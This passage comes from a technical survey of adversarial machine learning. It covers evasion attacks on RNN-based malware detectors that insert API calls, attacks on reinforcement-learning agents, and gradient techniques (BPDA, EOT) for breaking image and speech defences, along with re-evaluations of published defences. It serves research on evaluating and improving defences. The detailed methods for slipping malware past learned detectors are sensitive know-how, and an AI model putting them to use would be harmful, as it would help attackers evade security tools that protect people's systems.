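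Papernot and colleagues also attacked a small RNN that produced an output at each of ten steps. To alter its outputs at steps 5 and 8, they mainly changed the inputs at steps 4 and 6, relying on the hidden state to carry the effect forward. They showed this on an example and left a quantitative test for later.

### A recurrent network that inserts system calls

Hu and Tan (2017), in *Black-Box Attacks against RNN based Malware Detection Algorithms*, used RNNs to produce the attack as well. Their targets were malware detectors that classify a program by its sequence of *API calls*, the requests it makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or a network connection. Removing a call may stop the malware from working, so Hu and Tan only inserted calls. They argued that the earlier gradient attack could not insert calls because it only replaced existing items.

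Their *generative RNN* takes the malware's calls $x_1, \dots, x_T$ one at a time and updates a hidden state $h_t$. After each call, it computes probabilities $\pi_t$ for $M+1$ options, which are the $M$ possible API calls and a "null" call that means no insertion. It then samples an option and places it after $x_t$. The design allows several insertions at each position, but Hu and Tan used at most one to keep the sequences short. With this setting, the hidden state depends only on the program's original calls, not on the generator's earlier insertions.

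The attacker does not know the detector's structure or weights and receives only its verdicts. Hu and Tan therefore trained a *substitute RNN* to imitate it. The substitute processes the sequence in both directions and weights the hidden states by their importance, which should allow it to imitate simpler detectors too. Its gradients can show the generator which insertions to prefer, but only if they can pass through the sampling step. A sampled call is discrete, so a small change in $\pi_t$ usually leaves it the same. Hu and Tan got round this with *Gumbel-Softmax*, which replaces the sampled call with a weighted mixture of all the options:

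$$g_t^i = \frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_t^i + u_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log \pi_t^j + u_j)/\tau\big)}$$

The $u_i$ are random numbers, and $\tau$ is a temperature like the one in defensive distillation. Take three options with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and suppose the random numbers are equal. With $\tau = 0.5$ the weights are 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. With $\tau = 100$ they are about a third each, which is very different from any sequence a real program could produce. Hu and Tan searched for a good temperature between 1 and 100.

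The generator thus produces two versions of each altered sequence, one with actual calls for the detector and one with mixtures for the substitute. In each round of training, the detector labels the version with actual calls as malicious ($v=1$) or harmless ($v=0$). The substitute computes a probability $p_S$ that the mixed version is malicious, and the attacker adjusts its weights to reduce

$$L_S = -v\log p_S - (1-v)\log(1-p_S)$$

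which is small when the substitute agrees with the detector. Harmless programs go to both networks unaltered. The attacker then adjusts the generator to reduce

$$L_G = \log p_S - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\pi_t^{\text{null}}\big]$$

The first term lowers the probability of a malicious verdict, and the second, with weight $\gamma$, encourages null calls. As the generator changes, the substitute learns the detector's verdicts on the generator's latest sequences. The attacker needs new verdicts in every round of training, but none after training ends.

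Hu and Tan collected 180 programs, 70 per cent of them malware, and trained the attacker and six kinds of LSTM detector on separate parts of the collection. Before the attack, the detectors had a 91.14 to 93.97 per cent chance of ranking a random malicious test program above a random harmless one. Afterwards, according to Hu and Tan, the detectors missed most of the altered malware. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack...*, put the attack's success rate against an LSTM at 88 per cent. The test set had only 36 programs, so a single program could shift these rates by several percentage points.

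Hu and Tan's attack also produced a list of calls, not a working program. An inserted call to ExitProcess, for instance, would end the malware before it did any damage. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), this makes the attack infeasible in real life.

### The same kind of attack without a recurrent generator

Rosenberg and colleagues showed that an attacker can use gradients to choose which calls to insert. They also trained a substitute on the detector's verdicts, but they searched for each insertion directly. The attack picks a random position in a window of calls and tries every available call there. It keeps the call that shifts the window most nearly in the direction that lowers the malicious score, according to the substitute's gradient. Since an insertion pushes back all the later calls, the comparison covers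 the whole window, whereas Papernot and colleagues had to consider only the word they replaced. Calls that no longer fit move to the start of the next window. The attack repeats these steps until the detector classifies the window as benign.

Rosenberg and colleagues reported a success rate of 99.99 per cent against an LSTM. They also built a tool that adds the calls to a real program, with valid but harmless arguments, such as writing to a temporary file. The attack transferred to non-recurrent detectors, including feedforward networks and support vector machines.

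Rosenberg and colleagues attributed their advantage over Hu and Tan partly to the null calls, which Hu and Tan removed from the final sequence but kept in the gradient computation. Their comparison of 99.99 with 88 per cent was not controlled, because the 88 per cent apparently comes from Hu and Tan's own small collection, while Rosenberg and colleagues had 500,000 files. The comparison therefore does not show that a generator with memory is worse, though it does show that an attacker can evade an LSTM almost every time without one.

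### Defences for recurrent classifiers

*Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2019), from the same group, tested six ways to defend these detectors. The target was an LSTM that classified windows of 140 calls, drawn from 314 types, and the attacker could insert up to 93 calls per window. The white-box attack used the LSTM's own gradients, while the black-box attack used those of a substitute model. Without a defence, both succeeded at least 99.99 per cent of the time. The group then rebuilt the white-box attack for each defence. The table shows the percentage of attacks that each of five defences stopped.

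| Defence | White-box attack | Black-box attack | Attack rebuilt for the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence squeezing | 86.96 | 48.57 | 38.76 |
| Ensemble of nine networks on shifted windows | 86.27 | 56.79 | 22.72 |
| Generated nearest sequence | 50.49 | 57.38 | 13.18 |
| Nearest training example | 88.78 | 56.12 | 11.68 |
| Adversarial signatures | 75.36 | 75.38 | 11.65 |

*Sequence squeezing* groups API calls that programs use in similar ways, which reduces 314 call types to 157. It then replaces each call with a representative of its group. The detector classifies both the original and the squeezed sequence, and raises an alarm if its confidence scores for the two differ by more than 0.18. The rebuilt attack inserts only the representatives, because squeezing leaves them unchanged. It also attacks both versions of the sequence for up to ten rounds, until their scores are close enough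 to avoid the alarm.

*Adversarial signatures* are runs of five calls that occur in known adversarial sequences but never in harmless programs, and a single one triggers an alarm. The rebuilt attack checks each insertion and moves it if it would create a signature. The nearest-example defence classifies the most similar training sequence instead of the input, on the assumption that the attacker changes little. The attacker defeats it by inserting calls until the most similar training sequence is harmless. A variant that compares the input with artificially generated sequences also cut accuracy on ordinary programs from 91.81 to 64.55 per cent.

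The abstract reports the best result against the fixed attacks, a fall in the attacker's success rate from 99.9 to 15 per cent. Even with sequence squeezing, 61 per cent of the rebuilt attacks succeeded. The designers also ran these attacks on their own defences, in several cases with a limit of ten rounds, so another attacker might do better. Rosenberg and colleagues answer that a partial defence still delays an attacker who needs one particular program to get through. They consider an attacker with many malware programs less realistic, but squeezing would do little to stop such an attacker. If each program had an independent 61 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker with three would have a 94 per cent chance of at least one success.

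### Adversaries with memory in reinforcement learning

Attacks on reinforcement learning agents, which learn to choose actions that bring high total reward, also take place over many steps. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) attacked agents that control simulated walking robots. At each step the adversary changes the agent's sensor readings by at most $\varepsilon$, without changing the robot's true position. A misleading reading may do damage many steps later, so Zhang and colleagues trained the adversary by reinforcement learning too, using the negative of the agent's reward as the adversary's reward. The adversary can learn by running the agent, so it needs no access to the agent's gradients.

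Whether memory helps such an adversary depends on the agent. If a fixed agent reacts only to its current reading, the agent and its surroundings together form a Markov decision process for the adversary, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the adversary's choice. The best strategy then depends only on the present state, so remembering earlier steps adds nothing in principle. If the agent is an LSTM, however, its next action also depends on a hidden state that the adversary does not observe, and earlier readings may help to infer it. Zhang and colleagues used an LSTM adversary only against LSTM agents, "to ensure the adversary is powerful enough", and a feedforward network against the others.

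The feedforward adversary was already very strong, although it had no memory. An ordinary agent controlling Ant, a four-legged robot, earned an average reward of 5,687 without an attack. An attack that used gradients to change the agent's next action as much as possible reduced this to 1,759, and Robust Sarsa, an attack that first learns to estimate future reward, reduced it to 268. The feedforward adversary reduced it to −872 by making the robot move in the wrong direction. It thus gained a great deal from planning ahead.

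Across all agents in the study, the feedforward adversary did more damage than Robust Sarsa to 15 of 16 feedforward agents, and the LSTM adversary did more damage than Robust Sarsa to 8 of 12 LSTM agents. The LSTM adversary's lower share does not show that memory weakened it, because the LSTM agents were different and often better defended. Zhang and colleagues also put more effort into the learned adversaries, training between 100 and 200 for each agent and reporting the most damaging, compared with 30 versions of Robust Sarsa. They never attacked the same agent with both an LSTM and a feedforward adversary, which would have measured the value of memory.

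Memory can also help the defender. When a fixed adversary makes an agent's readings unreliable, the agent can use earlier readings to work out where it really is. In a small grid world, an adversary that shifted the agent's apparent position by one square repeatedly drove a memoryless agent into a trap. A controller with eight memory states earned nearly the full reward against the same adversary.

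### Memory, insertion and retraining

Attacks on sequences had high success rates, but the malware results do not support attributing this to the attacker's memory, because the strongest attack on an LSTM detector had no recurrent generator. Hu and Tan could have isolated the effect of memory by also testing a generator whose hidden state they reset before each call.

Insertion gives the attacker more room, but this is not enough by itself. When Rosenberg and colleagues inserted random calls, lengthening the sequence by about half, only 22.97 per cent of the attacks succeeded against the undefended LSTM. Using gradients raised this to 100 per cent with far fewer insertions. An attacker can also fool an RNN without insertion, as the replaced words in the film reviews show. For malware authors, being limited to insertion is partly a restriction, because they cannot safely delete or replace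 the calls that reveal a program as malicious. Rosenberg and colleagues think sequence squeezing held up best against rebuilt attacks because it reduces the choice of calls to insert.

Retraining made a larger difference. The sixth defence that Rosenberg and colleagues tested was a simple form of adversarial training, in which they replaced 14,000 malicious training samples with altered versions and trained the LSTM again. It stopped 48.32 per cent of white-box attacks, but only 11.16 per cent when the attacker ran the same procedure with gradients from the retrained network. The black-box attack got past this defence almost as often, with 12.39 per cent stopped.

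Zhang and colleagues' method, *alternating training with learned adversaries*, repeatedly updates the adversary against the current agent and then the agent against the current adversary. To test the finished agent, they trained new adversaries against it. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, an ordinary LSTM agent's reward fell from 5,609 to −886 under the worst attack, while that of an agent trained by alternation fell from 5,766 to 2,485. Adding a penalty for large changes in action after small changes in the readings raised the reward under the worst attack to 4,806. Across four robots, agents with both protections kept between 54 and 84 per cent of their normal reward.

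In all four cases, LSTM agents trained by alternation also kept more reward than feedforward agents trained the same way, even though they faced LSTM adversaries. This may differ from the malware result because Zhang and colleagues kept updating the adversary, whereas Rosenberg and colleagues computed their adversarial samples once, before retraining. But the two studies can't confirm this explanation, because walking robots and malware detectors differ in too many other ways.

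## 2018 to 2020: attacks written for each defence

Carlini and Wagner had found a way past each detector by hand. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues showed that many newer defences shared one weakness, obfuscated gradients, so techniques used to break one defence could be reused on the next. They examined nine defences accepted that year at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) whose designers claimed white-box robustness. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The team broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, while staying within the designers' own threat models. They left out two defences with mathematical proofs of robustness and one whose designers claimed only black-box robustness.

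The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not disprove their claims. The PGD training of Mądry and colleagues kept 47 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 0.031$. With $\varepsilon$ about half as large, the other method, which trained partly on examples computed against an earlier model, kept 15 per cent, close to what its designers had reported.

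### How defences lose their gradients

Athalye and colleagues distinguish three kinds of obfuscated gradients. *Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong because the defence contains a step such as rounding or because the computation is numerically unstable. *Stochastic gradients* occur when the defence makes random changes to the image or the network, so a gradient computed for one random draw may be useless for the next. *Vanishing and exploding gradients* usually come from defences that repeatedly feed their output back in as input. Differentiating through this loop can make the gradient extremely small or large, as happens when a recurrent network is unrolled over a long sequence.

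An attacker can often recognise these problems from test results that a working attack should not produce. A many-step attack should do better than a one-step attack, and a white-box attack at least as well as a black-box one. Random sampling within the budget should not find adversarial images where a gradient search finds none. A larger budget should help the attacker, and an unlimited one should guarantee success, since the attacker can then replace the image with one from another class. If any of these checks fails, the gradient attack is probably not working, though a defence may obfuscate its gradients and still pass all these checks.

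### Replacing a step that has no gradient

*Backward pass differentiable approximation* (BPDA) deals with shattered gradients. It generalises the attack that treats rounding as if it did nothing. If $g$ is the rounding and $L$ the classifier's loss, the attacker computes the rounded image exactly but replaces the derivative of $g$ with 1:

$$\nabla_x L(g(x)) \;\approx\; \nabla_u L(u)\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

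If the defence rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.1, a pixel with value 0.435 becomes 0.4. If the loss at 0.4 rises with brightness, a PGD step of 0.01 moves the original pixel to 0.445, which still rounds to 0.4. A second step moves it to 0.455, which rounds to 0.5. The attacker has changed the pixel by 0.02, within the limit of 0.031, but the classifier receives a pixel that has changed by 0.1. A pixel that starts at 0.40 can't reach the threshold of 0.45 within that limit, so moving it has no effect on the classifier's input. The approximate gradient doesn't account for this, and BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack.

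The same method works for other steps if the attacker can find a differentiable function that resembles them. The attacker uses this substitute only to compute derivatives. When Athalye and colleagues also used it to compute the output, the attack became much weaker or failed, because it was then optimising against a different model.

One of the ICLR defences, *thermometer encoding*, turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers wrote their own attack for these discrete inputs. Under this attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50 per cent, or 80 per cent when they also used the attack for adversarial training. Examples transferred from another model had already reduced the 80 per cent to 67, a sign of obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues replaced each abrupt switch from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp on the backward pass. This reduced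 accuracy to zero without adversarial training and to 30 per cent with it. Adversarial training without the encoding does better, probably because the encoded network had trained only against the designers' weaker attack.

### Averaging over randomness

For stochastic gradients the attacker can use *expectation over transformation* (EOT). If the defence applies a random transformation $t$ to the image, the attacker looks for a change that works on average:

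$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[L(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x L(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(t_i(x))$$

At every step the attacker draws $n$ new transformations, computes a gradient for each, and moves the image in the direction of the average gradient. Suppose four draws give one pixel the gradients 3, −2, 2 and −1. A single draw has an even chance of pointing the wrong way, but the average is 0.5, and its positive sign gives the direction that helps overall.

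One ICLR defence resized each image at random and added a random border. Its designers attacked it using a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, which reduced its accuracy on ImageNet to 32.8 per cent. They dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. But EOT needs only a sample of the patterns at each step, and it cannot overfit to a fixed set because it draws a new sample each time. It reduced accuracy to zero, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten tries. They combined EOT with BPDA against a defence that deleted pixels at random and filled them in again, and against one that rebuilt images from patches of clean images.

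A third technique, used against Defense-GAN, avoids the loops. Defense-GAN, a defence for handwritten digits, searches the images a generative model can produce for the one closest to its input, and classifies that image instead. Athalye and colleagues searched for adversarial images among the generative model's outputs, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. They found some for every digit, though these needed 1.46 times the usual distortion. The attack failed against the real defence, whose imperfect search changed the images. BPDA succeeded in only 45 per cent of cases, so Defense-GAN was the only defence they partly broke.

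One of the seven defences, a detector based on the distances between an image and its neighbours in the network's inner layers, did not require a new attack. Its designers had tried to evade it by adding a penalty to the attack's loss, but failed every time. The nearest neighbours change as the attack alters the image, so the gradient of the penalty pointed in an unhelpful direction. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and made adversarial images that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence. The detector accepted 97 per cent of them as normal.

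### Counting the best attack on each image

An invented example with four images shows how much depends on counting an image as lost when any attack succeeds.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | wrong | wrong | right | right | 50% |
| Attack B | right | right | wrong | wrong | 50% |
| Best attack for each image | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0% |

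Reporting one figure per attack would give 50 per cent as the worst result. If $f(a(x))$ is 1 when the classifier is right on image $x$ after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise, then

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\,\min_{a}\, f(a(x)) \;\le\; \min_{a}\,\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\, f(a(x))$$

and testers should report the left side. Carlini and colleagues add that it also settles comparisons in which one defence does better against attack A and another against attack B. They note that in practice the two sides are often close.

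Randomised defences need more careful evaluation, because repeating an attack also gives the defence more chances to fail by accident. If a classifier mislabels a clean image 10 per cent of the time, it has an 88 per cent chance of making at least one error in 20 tries, even without an attack. The ten-out-of-ten rule avoids this problem.

### What a test has to show

Resisting older attacks is weak evidence that a defence is secure. *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018) explained why with a toy cipher. A designer encrypts messages by shifting every letter 13 places, and an attacker reads them by shifting the letters back. If the designer changes the shift to 14, the old attack fails, but the cipher is no more secure.

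In 2019 Carlini and colleagues, who included both attackers and designers of defences, expanded such advice into a longer guide. They ask designers to attack the complete defence, including any preprocessing, with a loss suited to it. Designers should also ask why existing attacks might fail, then try to remove the obstacle. They also reject tests with zero-knowledge attackers. Carlini and Wagner later regretted not making clear in 2017 that they used such attackers only to expose the weakest detectors.

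An attack can also fail because of a mistake in the attack itself, and much of the guide is about ruling this out. It advises testers to double the number of steps and check that the success rate stays the same. White-box attacks on CIFAR-10 usually need fewer than 100 or 1,000 steps, though an attack on one defence needed a million. The guide also advises testers to start from several random points and try at least one attack that uses no gradients. If the defence is random, they should fix the random choice, confirm that the attack then works, and bring the randomness back gradually. Anyone who invents an attack should first try it on a model known to be weak.

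No classifier can do better than guessing at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, because an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square. A plot of accuracy against $\varepsilon$ should therefore extend until accuracy falls to the level of guessing. Designers should also report accuracy on ordinary images and release their code and trained models. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defences as attacking them.

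Carlini and colleagues warn against judging a defence by whether it satisfies their checklist. An ineffective defence might satisfy every item, and the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defences then known, did not satisfy them all.

### Thirteen defences with better tests

Designers began to test more carefully. The share who tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in the 2017 study of detectors to a third in the 2018 study and nearly all by 2020. That year, Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences from ICLR and two other leading machine learning conferences, chosen to represent different ideas. Under their attacks, all thirteen did substantially worse than their designers had claimed. The designers of twelve replied and confirmed the results.

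Unless the table says otherwise, the figures are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon$ of about 0.031.

| Defence | Claimed or earlier result | Re-tested result |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Detector that adds noise and compares logits | 71.4% of attacks detected | none detected |
| Generative classifier with detector | no single figure | all attacks succeed |
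| Compressing images with a Fourier method, MNIST | over 75% with 55 pixels changed | 14.8 changed pixels enough for half the images |
| Training loss based on distance to class centres | 24% | under 0.5% |
| Ensemble with error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble trained for diversity, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | 48.4% | 0% |
| Ensemble with low-precision networks | 13.5% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 1.5% |
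| Consistency check for speech | 93.6% chance of ranking an attacked recording as more suspicious than a normal one | none detected |
| Averaging over mixtures with other images | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Deleting and rebuilding pixels, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| One adversarially trained detector per class | 55% | 37% |
| Detector that combines noise with distance to the class boundary | no single figure | 0%, none detected |

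Some of the remaining accuracy in the table is not due to the defence. The classifier that averages over mixtures with other images already had 42.5 per cent robust accuracy without the averaging, so the defence added almost nothing. The detectors for each class still had 37 per cent after the new attack, which was lower than with ordinary adversarial training.

### k-winners-take-all

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) obfuscated gradients on purpose, whereas most of the ICLR designers had done so by accident. After each layer, the network keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a layer outputs 5.00, 3.01, 3.00 and 1.00, and $k = 2$. The next layer receives 5.00, 3.01, 0 and 0. A tiny change to the image may raise the third value above the second, and the next layer then receives about 5, 0, 3 and 0. Different weights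 apply to each place, so the output jumps, which can cause further jumps in later layers.

Xiao and colleagues proved, under assumptions about random weights, that even small changes to the image almost always change which values a wide layer keeps. They argued that this rarely happens when the weights change instead of the image, so training still works. They also argued that BPDA should fail, because they knew of no smooth function that could stand in for the whole network and because approximating every layer would accumulate errors.

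When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss fluctuated instead of rising steadily. Close to an image, the loss stayed almost flat and then changed abruptly, so finding the direction that increased it required comparing points farther apart rather than using the gradient at a single point. They therefore estimated the average gradient around each image from 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation equal to the perturbation budget. After 100 steps of this attack, accuracy was 0 per cent for the normally trained network and 0.16 per cent for the adversarially trained one. An adversarially trained network of the same type with ordinary activations keeps more than 40 per cent.

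The attack did not need the smooth substitute that Xiao and colleagues thought BPDA required. They had run gradient attacks for only 20 to 40 steps, with no repeats. Their black-box test used examples computed on a separately trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest black-box attack. But two networks with the same design can differ considerably inside, and transferred examples typically succeed less than half the time, so querying the defended network itself would have been a harder test.

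### An ensemble trained to disagree

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) describes a way to train several networks together so that an image that fools one is less likely to fool the others. The networks should agree on the correct label but differ in how they rank the wrong ones. For a picture of a cat, one network might rank "dog" second and another might rank "deer" second. An attack that pushes the first network towards "dog" then has less effect on the other.

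The training objective measures this disagreement by removing the correct label from each network's vector of probabilities, scaling the remaining vectors to length 1, and computing the volume they span. For two networks with scaled vectors $u$ and $v$, the squared volume is $1-(u\cdot v)^2$. It is 0 if both networks give the wrong labels the same relative probabilities, and 1 if no wrong label gets probability from both. Training rewards a large volume as well as correct answers.

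Tramèr and colleagues found nothing in this objective that should spoil gradients, so they suspected that the tests were flawed. The designers had run PGD and two very similar attacks for only ten steps of size $\varepsilon/10$. With these settings, an attack that starts at the original image can reach the edge of the budget only if every step goes in the same direction, which leaves no steps to correct a mistake. The results also looked odd, because the ensemble scored 30.4 per cent at $\varepsilon = 0.02$, while a leading adversarially trained model scored 27.8 per cent.

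Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48 to 26 per cent. Increasing the number of steps to 50 reduced it to 20 per cent, and 250 steps reduced it to 10 per cent, beyond which more steps made no difference. Running the attack three times from different random starts reduced it to 7 per cent. For the remaining images, the team used the Brendel and Bethge attack, which starts from a heavily altered image that the model already mislabels and moves along the class boundary towards the original. Repeating this attack reduced accuracy to zero. Most of the drop therefore came from running a standard attack properly, and the designers could have discovered the problem by doubling the number of steps.

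### A consistency check for speech

*Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2018) defends DeepSpeech, a recurrent network that transcribes speech. An attacker adds faint noise to a recording so that the network transcribes a sentence the attacker chose. To detect this, the defence transcribes the first part of the recording alone, usually the first half, and compares the result with the beginning of the full transcription. The two should nearly match for normal speech. They may differ for an attacked recording, because the noise was designed to work on the whole recording.

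DeepSpeech processes a recording in both directions, so sounds in the second half can affect the transcription of the first. If the network ran only forwards, the hidden states for the first half would be the same with or without the second half, and the check would have little to detect.

Yang and colleagues had taken the results on obfuscated gradients seriously. They found that audio versions of rounding and smoothing failed against the new gradient techniques, and they tried several adaptive attacks on their own check. One attack, which was close to the right design, tried to make the system transcribe the full recording as the chosen sentence and the first part as the beginning of that sentence. It did not always succeed even with unlimited noise, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the attack must contain a mistake. They could not find it because the attack's code was not public.

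Their own version minimised

$$L(x') = L\big(f(x'),\,t\big) + L\big(f(x'_{\text{pre}}),\,t_{\text{pre}}\big)$$

where $t$ is the chosen sentence, $x'_{\text{pre}}$ is the first part of the recording and $t_{\text{pre}}$ is the matching beginning of $t$. The target for the first part has to come from $t$, not from the current full transcription. Early in the search that transcription is still wrong, and the two terms would pull the recording in different directions. Since the defence could also choose the cut at random, they attacked with cuts at a quarter, half and three quarters of the recording together. After each success they lowered the limit on the noise and continued.

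The attack always produced the chosen sentence and evaded the consistency check. The median noise level rose only from 41 without the defence to 46 with it, on a scale of 65,536 steps. *WaveGuard* (2021), which presents a later audio defence, accepts that the check is ineffective. Although the target was a recurrent network, the attacker did not need a separate one and only had to include the consistency check in the loss.

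### What the original tests had missed

Three of the thirteen defence papers tried no adaptive attacks. Several others reused techniques that had worked on older defences without fitting them to the new one. The paper on the pixel-rebuilding defence applied BPDA but did not average over the random choice of deleted pixels. Averaging over 40 choices lowered the standard model's accuracy from 35 to 15 per cent. The paper on the mixing defence averaged the finished results of several failed attacks. Averaging the gradient at every step instead would have guided the search.

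Choosing the wrong loss was another common mistake. In a defence with one detector per class, the classifier picks the class whose detector gives the highest score. The designers' attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes, which it could do by raising every detector's score equally, without changing the decision. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss *consistent* if a higher value always means a stronger attack. They targeted one wrong class at a time, raised its score above all the others, and kept the best result.

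The noise-based detector shows how a correct technique can fail with an unsuitable loss. It flags an image if adding noise changes the logits too much. This exposes PGD images, which the classifier mislabels with unusually high confidence, and images from attacks that seek the smallest change, which lie so close to the class boundary that noise pushes them back across it. The designers used EOT to find images that withstood noise, but they kept PGD's usual loss, so the classifier's confidence was still unusually high. Tramèr and colleagues instead made the logits match those of an ordinary image from another class. This alone reduced detection to 17 per cent, and adding EOT reduced it to zero.

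Adaptation thus explains only part of the difference between the claimed and re-tested results. Breaking the noise-based detector required a new objective, but breaking the ensemble mainly required more steps, and an existing attack broke the Fourier defence when applied to the compression and classifier together. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new optimisation methods for any of the thirteen defences. The attack that worked was usually simpler than the one the designers had tried, which made it easier to diagnose when it failed.

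### Can a tool do the adapting?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and must be designed by hand for each defence. They argued informally that, for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. Their experience also supported this conclusion. AutoAttack, then the leading automated attack, had been run on four of the same defences and only partly broke two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. It also could not be applied directly to detectors.

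The argument is convincing for a tool that runs the same fixed list of attacks every time, since a designer can build a defence to defeat that list. It is weaker against a tool that examines a defence and assembles an attack from known parts. Tramèr and colleagues had built their own attacks from known parts, such as BPDA, EOT and a choice of losses. The unsolved task was to recognise which parts to use against a given defence, and other researchers soon tried to automate that too.

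## 2018 to 2021: recurrent networks that learn how to attack

Tramèr and colleagues chose the loss, the gradient estimate and the number of steps by hand for each defence. Other researchers had meanwhile begun to automate the rule that turns each gradient into a change to the image, replacing PGD's fixed rule with a learned optimiser, usually a small recurrent network trained on similar problems. The attacker still has to supply a suitable loss and a usable gradient.

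### An LSTM in place of the update rule

The idea comes from ordinary network training, which also relies on hand-written update rules. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, replaced these rules with an LSTM. If $f$ is the loss to be reduced and $\theta_t$ the parameters after $t$ steps, their update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + s_t, \qquad (s_t, h_{t+1}) = m_\phi\big(\nabla f(\theta_t),\, h_t\big)$$

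The LSTM $m$, which has its own weights $\phi$, receives the current gradient and its hidden state, and returns a step $s_t$ and a new hidden state. To train it, Andrychowicz and colleagues ran it on many sample problems and adjusted $\phi$ to reduce the loss summed over all steps:

$$\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_f\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(\theta_t)\Big]$$

Only the final loss matters, but if the sum contained nothing else, the LSTM would get no direct feedback on its earlier steps.

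Andrychowicz and colleagues ran a copy of the same small LSTM for every parameter, because a single recurrent network with an input for each of tens of thousands of parameters would be far too large. The copies share their weights, so there is only one rule to learn, but each has its own hidden state. Two parameters with the same current gradient can therefore receive different steps if their earlier gradients differed. The researchers compare this to momentum, a hand-written method that adds part of the previous step to the next one, but an LSTM can learn how much of the past to keep.

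Their LSTM reduced the loss faster than four tuned hand-written optimisers on random quadratic functions and on a small network for MNIST digits. It also worked on networks with twice as many hidden units or with two hidden layers instead of one, but failed when the network used a different activation function. According to *Learning Gradient Descent* (2017), it performs well for 200 steps, but the loss rises sharply in much longer runs.

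Xiong and Hsieh (2020), in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, argued that these weaknesses matter less in adversarial training. At any moment in training, the attacker's problems share a loss and a classifier and differ only in the image and its label, so the optimiser doesn't need a rule that works on every kind of function. It also doesn't need to work over a long horizon, because the search usually lasts about ten steps.

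### Three steps on one pixel

An attack raises the loss and has to stay within the perturbation budget. For a pixel with value $x_t$, the learned update becomes

$$(\delta_t, h_t) = m_\phi(g_t, h_{t-1}), \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon(x_t + \delta_t)$$

where $g_t$ is the derivative of the classifier's loss with respect to that pixel. In an invented example, the hidden state is a single number that starts at zero, and the network is

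$$h_t = \tanh(g_t + 0.8\,h_{t-1}), \qquad \delta_t = \tanh(0.01\,h_t)$$

The pixel starts at 0.5, the budget is 0.031, and PGD uses steps of 0.01. Both attacks receive the same gradients here, although in practice the gradients would differ once the images differed.

| Step | Gradient | PGD's change | Pixel under PGD | Hidden state | RNN's change | Pixel under the RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
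| 1 | 1.0 | +0.0100 | 0.5100 | 0.76 | +0.0076 | 0.5076 |
| 2 | 0.8 | +0.0100 | 0.5200 | 0.89 | +0.0089 | 0.5165 |
| 3 | −0.3 | −0.0100 | 0.5100 | 0.39 | +0.0039 | 0.5204 |

At the third step, the gradient points towards darkening the pixel, so PGD undoes its second step. The recurrent network adds −0.3 to 0.8 × 0.89, which gives 0.41, and keeps brightening the pixel. Starting that step with a hidden state of zero, it would have darkened the pixel by 0.0029.

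Continuing is sensible if the gradient changed sign only because other pixels were moving at the same time, but a mistake if the loss peaks near 0.52. Training adjusts the weights, such as the 0.8 in this example, to whatever worked best on the training images.

The recurrent network also uses the size of the gradient, which PGD ignores, and learns the scale of its steps during training. A network with no hidden state could do both, so a comparison with PGD measures the combined effect of memory and learned step sizes.

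The example computes each step from the updated hidden state. Xiong and Hsieh's printed formula uses the previous state, which would make the first step of every attack zero.

### Learned attackers inside adversarial training

The first learned attackers in adversarial training were mostly convolutional networks, which process a whole image at once. In *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained such an attacker to raise a classifier's loss while training the classifier to lower it. They tried three versions of the attacker. One received only the image, one received the image and its gradient, and one applied the gradient version twice, recomputing the gradient before the second pass.

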